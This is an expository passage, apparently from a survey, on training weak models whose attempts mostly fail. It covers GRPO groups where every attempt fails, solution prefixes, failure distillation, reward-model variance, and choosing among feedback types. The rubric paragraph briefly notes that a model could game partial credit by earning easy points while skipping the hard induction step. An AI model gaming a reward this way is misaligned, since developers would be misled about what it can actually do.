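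Making groups larger doesn't help much either. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems and increased the group size from 8 to 16 while keeping total compute the same. The share of held-out problems the model solved rose from 30.1% to 31.7%. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs a thousand attempts on average to get its first success, and larger groups can't help a model that has no chance of succeeding.

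Developers can use extra attempts more efficiently. Many use dynamic sampling, in which the model attempts new problems until there are enough mixed groups to fill a batch. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) describes a method that decides how many attempts to make at a problem as the results come in. This method used 22% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling. When combined with a method that predicts which problems will be useful, it used 67% fewer and did slightly better than dynamic sampling.

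A rare pass may also be a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single pass among 16 attempts gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each pass in an evenly split group. On a question with four options, random guessing would produce four passes in 16 on average, so a single pass is no evidence of reasoning. Guessing can also succeed on ordinary mathematics problems. In one common training set, about a quarter of the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. On those problems, a model that picked one of the 21 numbers at random each time would have a 54% chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts. A method that keeps trying until something passes is especially likely to reinforce such guesses.

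To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues give every pass the same weight, however rare. A model with half a billion parameters trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 34.2% under GRPO. Most of the gain came from questions with a small set of possible answers.

### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

Another option is to spend less time on problems the model can't yet solve. If *k* of *G* attempts pass, there are $k(G-k)$ ways to pair a pass with a fail. With eight attempts, one pass gives 7 pairs and four passes give 16. This suggests that a problem is most useful when the model solves it about half the time, though Beliaev notes that arguments like this don't prove it.

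Zhou and colleagues rate each problem by how often the model fails it and how confident the model is in its attempts. The problems with the highest ratings get larger updates and a fresh round of attempts. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 30.6% before training to 71.5%, and the method did better than other reinforcement learning methods across twelve tests.

The best way to measure a problem's usefulness is unclear. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) tried six formulas for deciding how to divide attempts among problems, and one small model's final score on a mathematics test ranged from 54.2% to 58.0% depending on the formula.

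A model's success rate on a problem also changes as it learns, so Luo and colleagues keep a running average for each problem. Successful attempts at problems of middling difficulty get full weight in reinforcement learning, while those at very easy or very hard problems get less. For failed attempts, the method uses self-distillation. A copy of the model is given a successful attempt at the same problem, and the model learns to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. If no attempt in the current group succeeded, the program looks for one in a store of earlier successes. The method averaged 79.5% on five tests of science questions and tool use, about 9.5 points more than GRPO. But it can't use self-distillation on a problem the model has never solved, because the store has no successful attempt at that problem.

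Selecting which problems to train on can't by itself make an unsolvable problem solvable. When Beliaev dropped the problems that the model never solved and trained it on the rest, the model solved 30.8% of the held-out problems, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO.

The wrong answers may indicate which unsolved problems are within reach. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model was more likely to improve on problems where its initial wrong answers were more varied. The analysis also separately examined problems that the model had never solved. Attempts with the same wrong answer tended to share the same mistake in reasoning, so ten identical wrong answers probably represent one failed approach.

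### Starting partway through a solution

Instead of waiting for the model to reach a problem's level, developers can make the problem easier. Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and asks it to finish. The longer the prefix, the more often the model succeeds, so a program can adjust the length to keep the success rate near 50%:

1. Before training, the model attempts a sample of problems with prefixes of different lengths. The program picks the length at which about half the attempts pass.
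2. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes and easier ones shorter.
3. Every ten training steps, the program measures the recent success rate and adjusts the length of all the prefixes.
4. In roughly the last fifth of training, the program shortens the prefixes to nothing, so that the model practises solving whole problems.

To choose the next length, the program draws a straight line through the last two measurements. If $\rho_t$ is the share of the solution given and $s_t$ is the resulting success rate, the next share is

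$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+(0.5-s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t-\rho_{t-1}}{s_t-s_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose the model succeeded 40% of the time when given the first 60% of the solution, and 45% of the time when given 65%. Each extra percentage point of the solution raised the success rate by one point, so the program will give the model 70% next. As the model improves, the same formula shortens the prefixes. The model learns only from the part it writes itself.

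The table shows the share of 1,000 held-out problems that the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved without a prefix. All the trained versions used the same amount of compute, excluding the initial measurements.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Imitating full solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Prefixes of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Prefixes adjusted during training | 48.2% |

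Fixed prefixes worked less well because they soon gave too much help on many problems, while every attempt at the hardest problems still failed. The exact target success rate mattered less. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results, but a target of 12.5% reduced the final score to 41.9%.

Before training, the model had failed all 16 attempts at many of the problems. After training with this method, it solved about 17% of these in a single attempt with no prefix. The model may have been able to solve some of them occasionally before training, since a model with a 1% success rate fails 16 times in a row 85% of the time. But at that rate, it would solve only about 1% of them in a single attempt.

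Smaller models gained more. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 41.8%, up from 19.6% with GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.1%, up from 54.9%. The method requires a worked solution to every problem, and Beliaev tested it only on mathematics with reliable answer checking. Finishing the last third of a proof may also be a different skill from finding the idea that starts it.

If there is no worked solution, a stronger model can help repair a failed attempt. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that take dozens of steps to fix software or research a question. Its method, SPLICE, takes one attempt from a group in which every attempt failed. A stronger model reads the attempt, picks the point where it went wrong and writes three short continuations from there. The original model then tries to finish the task three times from the end of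 each continuation. It learns to imitate any continuation that led to a success, with more weight on those that led to more successes.

This tests whether the weaker model can use the help, which a correct solution from the stronger model wouldn't show. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 25.7% of the tasks on a software test, compared with 15.9% after GRPO and 11.2% before either kind of training. It also learned to complete 18.9% of the software tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% under GRPO. Imitating the stronger model's complete solutions before GRPO worked nearly as well, at 24.4%, but took more compute.

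### Turning failed attempts into lessons

Zhang, Chen and colleagues use failures without repairing them. In their method, Self-Retrospection Distillation, the model predicts what could go wrong with a task before seeing any attempt at it. A teacher copy of the model gets the same request but also sees a failed attempt, the correct answer and, where available, a note on the error. At each word of the original model's prediction, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's:

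$$L=\sum_t D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid \text{task, failed attempt, answer},z_{<t})\;\big\|\;p_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid \text{task},z_{<t})\big).$$

Here $z_{<t}$ is the part of the prediction written so far, and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the failed attempt was a program that crashed on an empty list, the teacher is more likely to warn about empty lists, and the model learns to do the same without having seen the crash. The loss doesn't depend on differences between rewards, so a group of attempts that all fail can provide as much training as a mixed one.

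Zhang, Chen and colleagues add this loss to an ordinary GRPO-style loss with a small weight. The result was clearest for the 2-billion-parameter model whose groups almost all failed. With reinforcement learning alone, its success rate on the training problems never rose above 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. With the added loss and the same number of attempts, it reached 60.6%.

That figure measures success during training, but stronger models did improve on new problems. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% on three competition mathematics tests, up from 46.2% with GRPO alone, and a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6%, up from 55.1%. The models didn't have to write any warnings during the tests, so learning to predict mistakes must have changed how they worked on the problems.

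Much of the benefit may come from giving the teacher the correct answer. A copy of the model given only its own failed proof might not identify what was wrong with it. Like the prefix method, this approach uses information that the pass/fail marks don't contain.

### Why an accurate ranking can still teach slowly

A reward model that can rank failures gives the policy something to learn from, but a correct ranking isn't enough if the rewards are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when the policy's usual outputs get nearly equal rewards, however accurately the reward model ranks them. They measure the spread by the variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs *y* and *y′* from the policy:

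$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,\operatorname{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a weak model never writes a correct proof, and half of its failed proofs are promising and half are hopeless. One reward model gives a correct proof 1, a promising failure 0.1 and a hopeless one 0. Another gives them 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Both rank every pair correctly, but the variance of the weak model's rewards is 0.0025 with the first reward model and 0.25 with the second, a hundred times as large.

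Razin and colleagues showed that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is the average over all the training prompts. In the example, the reward model with the smaller gaps raises this minimum by a factor of about 4.6. An all-fail group is the extreme case, with a variance of zero. Because the formula uses an average over prompts, easier problems with more varied results can keep training moving even if the hardest ones contribute nothing.

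The formula gives only a minimum time, so large gaps don't guarantee fast learning. Razin and colleagues also analysed a simplified policy with a reward model that strongly favours one good output. Their upper limit on the training time is inversely proportional to how often the policy produces that output at the start. If a weak model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, training may take a very long time even with this reward model.

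They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different data and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same overall scale. The sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had the smallest variance, at 0.111. The policy trained with it improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models, including one that ranked only 66% of the policy's outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.630.

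Accuracy still matters, because a policy that learns quickly from an inaccurate reward model may learn the wrong behaviour. In longer runs with the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. Early improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

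The variance depended heavily on the source of the comparisons. The reward model with a variance of 0.630 was trained entirely on comparisons between the policy's own outputs. One trained only on comparisons from an existing collection of other answers had a variance of 0.314 and was less accurate on the policy's outputs, at 59%. This is a reason to have people compare a weak model's own failures, even when better answers are available. GRPO can also enlarge small gaps in reward by dividing by the standard deviation, but this enlarges the reward model's errors too.

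### Changing the task or changing the question

People who collect human feedback can similarly change the task so that the outputs receive a range of ratings, or keep the task and ask raters a question that distinguishes between the failures.

Making the task easier can make ordinary ratings useful again. In the earlier example of a mathematician rating proofs, a rating was about seven times as informative when half the ratings were above the bottom category as when 1.7% were. Giving the model enough of a proof that half its attempts to finish it are acceptable could bring a similar gain. The standard for an acceptable proof stays the same, so the ratings also show whether the model is improving.

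People can adjust the task's difficulty themselves. In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) let users watch simulated agents learn and make the task easier or harder at ten points during training. The agents earned a reward only for reaching a goal, so at first they had almost nothing to learn from on the full task. In a grid world, an agent trained only on the full task failed with more than three obstacles. When users gradually added obstacles during training, the agent could handle five.

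Another task shows how an easy version can teach the wrong skill. The agent had to get over a wall that a program raised on a fixed schedule. It learned to jump over low walls, but it could get over the highest ones only by fetching a block and climbing on it. After millions of steps of practice without the block, it failed to adapt. Two agents trained by users did better, but only one of them beat an agent that had faced the full task from the start. The study shows that people can set a useful curriculum, but it had too few users to show that they usually do.

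The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) found it unclear what strategies people follow when they put tasks in order. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants taught a robot by demonstration, and a program chose the situations at first. About 54% of participants later mentioned choosing increasingly difficult situations themselves, so people may learn to set a curriculum by seeing one.

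Examples that look easy to a person may not be easy for a model. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) found that the linguistic complexity of a text didn't predict how hard it was for a model to learn from. How hard people found the specific task was a better predictor. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) points out that even good difficulty labels go out of date, because experts assign them once while the model keeps changing. Training in easy-to-hard order can still help. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025), a language model improved significantly when it trained on text people had written in simple language before moving on to everyday text.

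Failed attempts can be compared with each other without making the task easier. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes a reward model that reads a whole group of answers and ranks them, placing every correct answer above the incorrect ones but also ranking the incorrect ones among themselves. If four failed proofs receive rewards of 1 to 4 by rank, GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, instead of four zeros. Training then makes the two better failures more likely, with the risks that come from rewarding a failure. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes between failures without a judge, by giving agents credit for progress and for reaching situations they haven't been in before.

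The better choice depends on whether the developer has a correct proof. If so, it's easy to give the model half of the proof to complete, and ratings of its attempts have a fixed meaning. If nobody has solved the problem, a mathematician may still be able to tell which of two failed attempts contains the more promising idea.

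## Which kinds of feedback suit a weak model, and when should they change?

A mathematician comparing two failed proofs may see where one goes wrong or how to repair it, but the comparison records only which proof is better. Other forms of feedback can capture errors and repairs, but they take more effort, and some require a person who can do the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best form can also change as a system learns.

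### Feedback that says more than a ranking

| Form | What the person supplies | How it trains the model | Main cost | If the person can't do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete good output | The model imitates it, or a reward model learns to prefer it | Doing the whole task | Doesn't work |
| Correction or edit | A better version of the model's output | The same two ways | Making the repair | Works for flaws they can fix |
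| First wrong step | The position of the earliest error | A reward model learns which steps are correct | Reading as far as the error | Works if they can check each step |
| Written criticism | An explanation of what is wrong | The model revises its output, and the revision forms a pair with the original | Reading and writing | Works if they can explain the fault |
| Rubric | Marks on a list of criteria | The total serves as a graded reward | Writing the list, then checking each item | Works if an expert writes the list |

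A demonstration gives a weak model an example of success, which its own failures can't provide. Judging the model's behaviour usually demands less of a trainer than demonstrating the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that a trainer who evaluates behaviour doesn't have to be an expert at performing the task.

A demonstration can also be very informative, because the person could have done so many other things. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each form of feedback as a choice from a set of options *C*. The chance that the person chooses option *c* is

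$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where *r* is the reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has as many as there are ways to attempt the task. Suppose the best option is worth one point more than each of 999 others. A person with a β of 10 demonstrates the best option 96% of the time. With a β of 2 they do so less than 1% of the time, but they still prefer it to a single alternative 88% of the time. This fits a finding in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022). Demonstrations provided the most information when the person was highly reliable, and comparisons gained the advantage when the person made more mistakes.

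*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) argues that corrections are easier to give than full demonstrations, especially when the person and the machine sense and move in different ways. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on software for collecting feedback, explains that a correction can train the policy directly or be turned into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original.

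A rater can choose the better of two answers from a language model and then edit it. This ranks three answers (edited, chosen, rejected), which gives three pairs instead of one. The edited answer may be better than anything the model can write, which helps if all its own answers are poor. But if a proof contains nothing worth keeping, editing it means writing a new one. And if the edit is small, the two versions are so alike that DPO can make both less likely. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' tests, the anchored loss APO-zero worked better on revised answers.

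Marking the first wrong step can separate failures that would all get the lowest mark. Suppose a proof has 12 steps and the first error is in step 4. Steps 1 to 3 count as correct and step 4 as wrong, while the later steps get no label because they may depend on the error. If a reward model gives step *t* a probability $s_t$ of being correct, and the first error is in step *k*, it can learn by minimising

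$$-\sum_{t<k}\log s_t-\log(1-s_k).$$

The mathematician can stop reading at the error, so this feedback takes the least work when the model fails early. But the position of the error is a poor reward on its own, because a proof that restates the problem for six steps before going wrong would score higher than one that tries a promising idea and slips at step 3.

*Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer and Riezler, 2019) used a related form of feedback for translation. A simulated person marked the correct parts of a translated sentence, and training made only those words more likely. A very weak model could face a floor effect here too, since a translation with no correct parts provides no training signal.

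Written criticism can explain an error as well as locate it. A mathematician might write that step 4 divides by a number that could be zero. The developer can show this comment to the model, ask for a revision and have the mathematician compare the two versions. Self-Retrospection Distillation instead showed notes on errors to a teacher copy of the model. Both methods need a model that can use the comment, and a weak one may repeat the mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites an experiment in which language taught complex concepts more effectively than demonstrations did.

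A rubric divides one mark into several. For a proof by induction, it might give one point for the base case, one for stating the hypothesis, three for the induction step and one for the conclusion. Two failed proofs could score 2 and 1 instead of both scoring zero. Once an expert has written the rubric, less expert graders may be able to apply it. But a model could learn to earn the other three points on every proof without attempting the induction step, which is the hard part. A developer could reduce this usual risk of partial credit by giving the point for the hypothesis only if the proof goes on to use it.

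### Testing six forms of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) compared six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks, of which six involved robot locomotion, one a robot arm and three driving. A program generated all the feedback, using the true reward and expert policies trained on that reward.

| Feedback | What the program supplied | What the reward model learned |
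|---|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10 for a clip | To predict the mark |
| Comparison | The better of two clips, leaving out close pairs | To prefer the better clip |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert policy | To prefer it to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's attempt from the same starting point as a clip | To prefer it to the original clip |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | To predict that reward |
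| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | To prefer the better group |

The researchers trained each reward model on about 10,000 pieces of feedback, then used the finished model to train a policy. They repeated this with five sets of feedback.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations worked better on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. In three environments, at least one form of feedback produced policies that performed as well as the expert policies. On Swimmer and a four-legged ant, policies did much worse than they would have with the true reward. Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments.

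Descriptions probably did well because each one assigned a reward to a particular kind of moment, whereas a rating or comparison covered clips of up to 50 steps and the reward model had to infer which steps mattered. But few people could assign a reward to every combination of joint angles that resembles a stumble, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. Equal numbers also don't mean equal effort, since recording 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer than giving 10,000 ratings.

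The researchers then added errors at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0. For ratings, they drew the errors from a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale, with a standard deviation of ten times the noise level, so a level of 0.5 meant 5 points on a ten-point scale. For comparisons, they added noise to the clips' rewards and reversed the preference if this changed which clip scored higher, so most mistakes were between clips with similar rewards. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded positions and actions.

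Descriptions tolerated errors best overall. Noise reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more sharply, but it often affected the policies less than the reward models. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise made the reward model concentrate on pairs with clear differences. These errors were random, whereas a real rater might consistently prefer the tidier of two failures.

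A reward model's agreement with the true reward did not reliably predict how well a policy trained on it would perform. For the ant, agreement was high but the policy did badly. For a simulated humanoid, the reward model trained on demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward, but the resulting policy performed nearly as well as the experts. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single form of feedback on a running cheetah, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than single forms did on average. In earlier trials on the cheetah, every pair of forms that excluded corrections did better than either form alone.

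These experiments don't show which form of feedback suits a weak model, because the clips came from policies at 20 stages of training, from poor to expert. The rating scale divided this whole range into equal steps, so clips from a policy that had learned nothing would probably fall into the lowest few categories. Corrections might also be less useful, since even an expert couldn't always recover from the position where a weak policy had left the robot.

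### What comparisons can't reveal without good outputs

In theory, comparisons can narrow down the reward more than demonstrations or corrections can. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved this for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, such as distance from a goal and contact with lava. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour. If Φ(ξ) lists the totals of the features in trajectory ξ, with later moments counting less, a person who prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ leaves only the weights *w* for which

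$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0.$$

The fewer weights remain, the less doubt there is about the reward.

Demonstrations and corrections are special cases of comparisons. A demonstration is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting point, and a correction is better than the attempt it replaces. Comparing every pair of trajectories therefore provides all of that information, and usually more. Suppose a robot can follow a path, wade through mud or cross lava. A demonstration of the path shows that it is better than the other two routes, but not which of those is worse. Comparing mud with lava would show this. A correction could too, but corrections can't rank trajectories that start in different places.

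Larian and colleagues state in three propositions that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops (where a person halts a run). The propositions require at least one comparison whose result doesn't already follow from the other form of feedback.

The proof assumes that people can compare any two trajectories that are possible in the environment, including the best ones, which a weak model never produces. The robot from the earlier example should stop 5 metres along a track but has only stopped at 1, 2 or 3 metres. If the reward is higher the closer the robot stops to an unknown target, comparisons of those stops show only that the target is beyond 2.5 metres. A demonstration that stops at 5 metres shows that the target is exactly there, because the person chose that position over every other. When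 people compare only the weak model's trajectories, one demonstration can therefore reveal more than unlimited comparisons. The developer can avoid this limit by adding a demonstration or a stronger model's output to the comparisons.

The propositions also assume that feedback is unlimited and free of errors. With only five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Comparisons needed 15 to 20 answers to become about as precise as demonstrations. Larian and colleagues counted pieces of feedback rather than the time each took, so comparisons could still take less time overall if a demonstration took twenty times as long as a comparison.

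Comparing random pairs can waste much of that effort. In another grid world, where the main danger was lava, two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Rewards learned from random comparisons therefore led to worse behaviour than rewards learned from emergency stops, which tended to come just before the robot entered the lava. Comparisons between a weak model's outputs could be just as uninformative when the outputs fail in similar ways.

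### Changing the format during training

Starting with demonstrations can give people something worth comparing. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that each comparison contains very little information, so a robot may need enormous amounts of data, especially without demonstrations to start from.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this sequence on nine Atari games in 2018. The policy first learned to imitate human play, and a reward model then began learning from comparisons of the policy's clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true score. Demonstrations helped greatly in four games, including the two where comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons after demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough to improve play significantly. Ibarz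 and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Demonstrations made little difference in most of the other games and worsened performance in Enduro, where the human player was relatively poor. In Private Eye, the policy got worse when training moved from imitation to comparisons. The researchers avoided this by automatically pairing clips of the demonstrations with clips of the early policy and labelling the demonstrations as better. Demonstrations may therefore still help to train the reward model after the policy has finished imitating them.

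In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a program working in simulated grid worlds repeatedly selected whichever form of feedback it expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons became best later, for fine-tuning the reward. But the program started with little information about the reward, which is different from having a weak policy, since a developer might understand the goal perfectly well while the model still fails at everything.

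On a limited budget, every demonstration leaves less money for comparisons. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this trade-off in language models. They gave each model 100 to 20,000 training examples for a task, divided between supervised fine-tuning on good answers and preference tuning on pairs of answers. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school-level mathematics.

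With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending everything on good answers worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend more on pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on good answers worked about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters spent on them. However, spending nothing on good answers worked badly, particularly in mathematics. Moving less than 10% of the budget to good answers raised scores on analytical tests, such as school-level mathematics, by 15–20%.

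The reason seems to be that the untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages the step-by-step solutions the task needs. A few good answers teach the model the format, which makes it a better reference for preference tuning. Weakening the penalty also helped slightly, which supports this explanation.

These results assume that a good answer and a preference cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50–$1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human preference. They tried cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, and under most of them, spending more on preferences after some initial fine-tuning was still worthwhile. But a correct proof of a hard theorem might cost hundreds of times as much as a comparison, and there may be nobody who can write one.

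Their study comes close to testing how feedback should change under a fixed budget, but every model followed the same order and learned from pairs prepared in advance. Neither this study nor the Atari experiments had people switch from comparisons to ratings as a model improved. Metz and colleagues leave using different forms of feedback at different stages to future work.

A developer could also collect two forms of feedback at once. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), earlier studies found that adding ratings to comparisons speeds up learning under certain assumptions about errors, but demands more of the rater. A weak model would learn little from the ratings at first, because nearly all would be the lowest possible, but they would show when it starts to produce acceptable outputs. Edits could also show improvement, since they get shorter as the model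 gets better.

Changing the format doesn't mean discarding the earlier feedback. If the choices are independent once the reward is known, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(c_1,\ldots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(c_i\mid r).$$

Each form of feedback can have its own β, so an unreliable demonstration can count less than a careful comparison. If people choose the form themselves, their choice is also evidence. A person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it suggests that no correction was good enough. Similarly, a rater who rejects an answer when they could have edited it may be showing that it wasn't worth repairing.

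### Signs that it is time to switch

**The share of lowest marks** is the most direct sign of a floor effect. In the earlier proofs example, ratings became more informative than comparisons once about one in ten ratings was above the bottom category. This threshold will differ between tasks, and a small sample can miss it. If 20 out of 200 ratings are above the bottom, the true share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Developers should also check each kind of prompt separately. If 20% of all ratings are above the bottom, the figure might be 40% for easy problems and zero for an equal number of hard ones. Ratings would then suit the easy problems, but the hard ones would still need comparisons or demonstrations. Rating saved outputs again can show whether the share changed only because the raters' standards did.

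**The tie rate** is the share of comparisons in which raters don't pick a winner. If a comparison takes four minutes and 20% end in ties, each winner takes five minutes of rating on average. At a tie rate of 60%, each takes ten. If the tie rate is high and nearly all outputs get the lowest mark, the model may be repeating the same failure, in which case it needs demonstrations or more varied attempts. If the rate is high and most outputs are acceptable, the model may have already learned most of what comparisons can teach it. Raters should be able to report "I can't tell" separately from "equally good", because a pair that is too hard to judge needs a better-informed rater.

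**Agreement on repeated comparisons** reveals guessing that the tie rate misses. Suppose a rater picks the better output with probability *p*, and judges the same pair again without remembering the first answer. The two answers agree with probability

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

for a rater who does better than chance.

| Agreement | Accuracy it implies | Information about which output is better |
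|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 52% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 58% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 68% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 82% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

A rise in agreement from 52% to 58% makes each comparison about four times as informative. But the formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. If the rater is always right about half the pairs and guesses on the rest, agreement is 75% and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but the true accuracy is 75%. High agreement can also come from a consistent mistake, such as always choosing the longer proof. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that feedback also depends on the person's knowledge and tiredness, so low agreement late in a session may be a reason to take a break rather than change the format.

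**Cost per useful label** brings these measures together, but it depends on what counts as useful. Kreutzer and Riezler measured usefulness by how much the model improved. A second model, the regulator, chose the form of feedback for each sentence and earned a reward of

$$\frac{\text{improvement in translation quality}}{\text{cost of the feedback}+1}.$$

Each regulator chose whether to ask for a full correction, ask for the correct parts to be marked, or let the translation model train on its own output. Human effort was simulated and measured as the number of characters typed or words marked, so self-training required none. Full corrections raised translation quality the most, by 0.6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, but required 417,000 character edits. Letting the regulators choose raised it by 0.4 to 0.5 points with as little as 1/23 of that effort.

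The regulator hardly changed its mix of feedback after the first 100 training steps, so the experiment gives little support for switching by stage. But the experiment began with a competent translation model, and a weak one might have needed a different sequence. The regulator's reward also depended on immediate improvement, which favoured low-effort feedback over corrections that would have helped more in the long run. A developer who switches formats after a short trial could make the same mistake. Short trials of each format, like those Shah and colleagues recommend, should therefore measure later performance as well as label quality.

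### When outputs are all good or too hard to judge

As a model improves, ratings can reach a ceiling where almost every output gets a 5. Ratings then provide little information about which output is better, and comparisons can become useful again. The developer could also set harder tasks or write a more demanding rubric. If raters find no difference between outputs that matters to them, more feedback on the same tasks may not be worth collecting.

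Demonstrations can hurt a model once it is better than the people who provide them. In Enduro, the one game where demonstrations did harm, the trained policies outplayed the human expert in every version of the experiment. Edits can still help, because a person may spot a flaw in an answer even if they couldn't have written the answer themselves.

Finding the first wrong step can also become less reliable as proofs get longer and better. Suppose a mathematician mistakenly rejects 2% of correct steps. If a weak model's proof goes wrong at step 3, there is only about a 4% chance that they reject one of the two earlier steps. In a correct proof of 60 steps, there is about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking each reported error a second time would remove many false alarms but take more reviewing time.

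The hardest case is when outputs look good but people can't tell whether they are. Ratings may be high, ties rare and repeated judgements consistent because raters agree about clarity or length, so a developer would see none of the signs for switching. To test for this problem, the developer can insert a serious error into copies of outputs known to be correct and ask people to compare each copy with its original. If they prefer the correct version in only 55 of 100 pairs, they may be guessing. A new feedback format alone is unlikely to help these raters. They need more time, more expertise or an independent check, such as running the program or using a proof checker.
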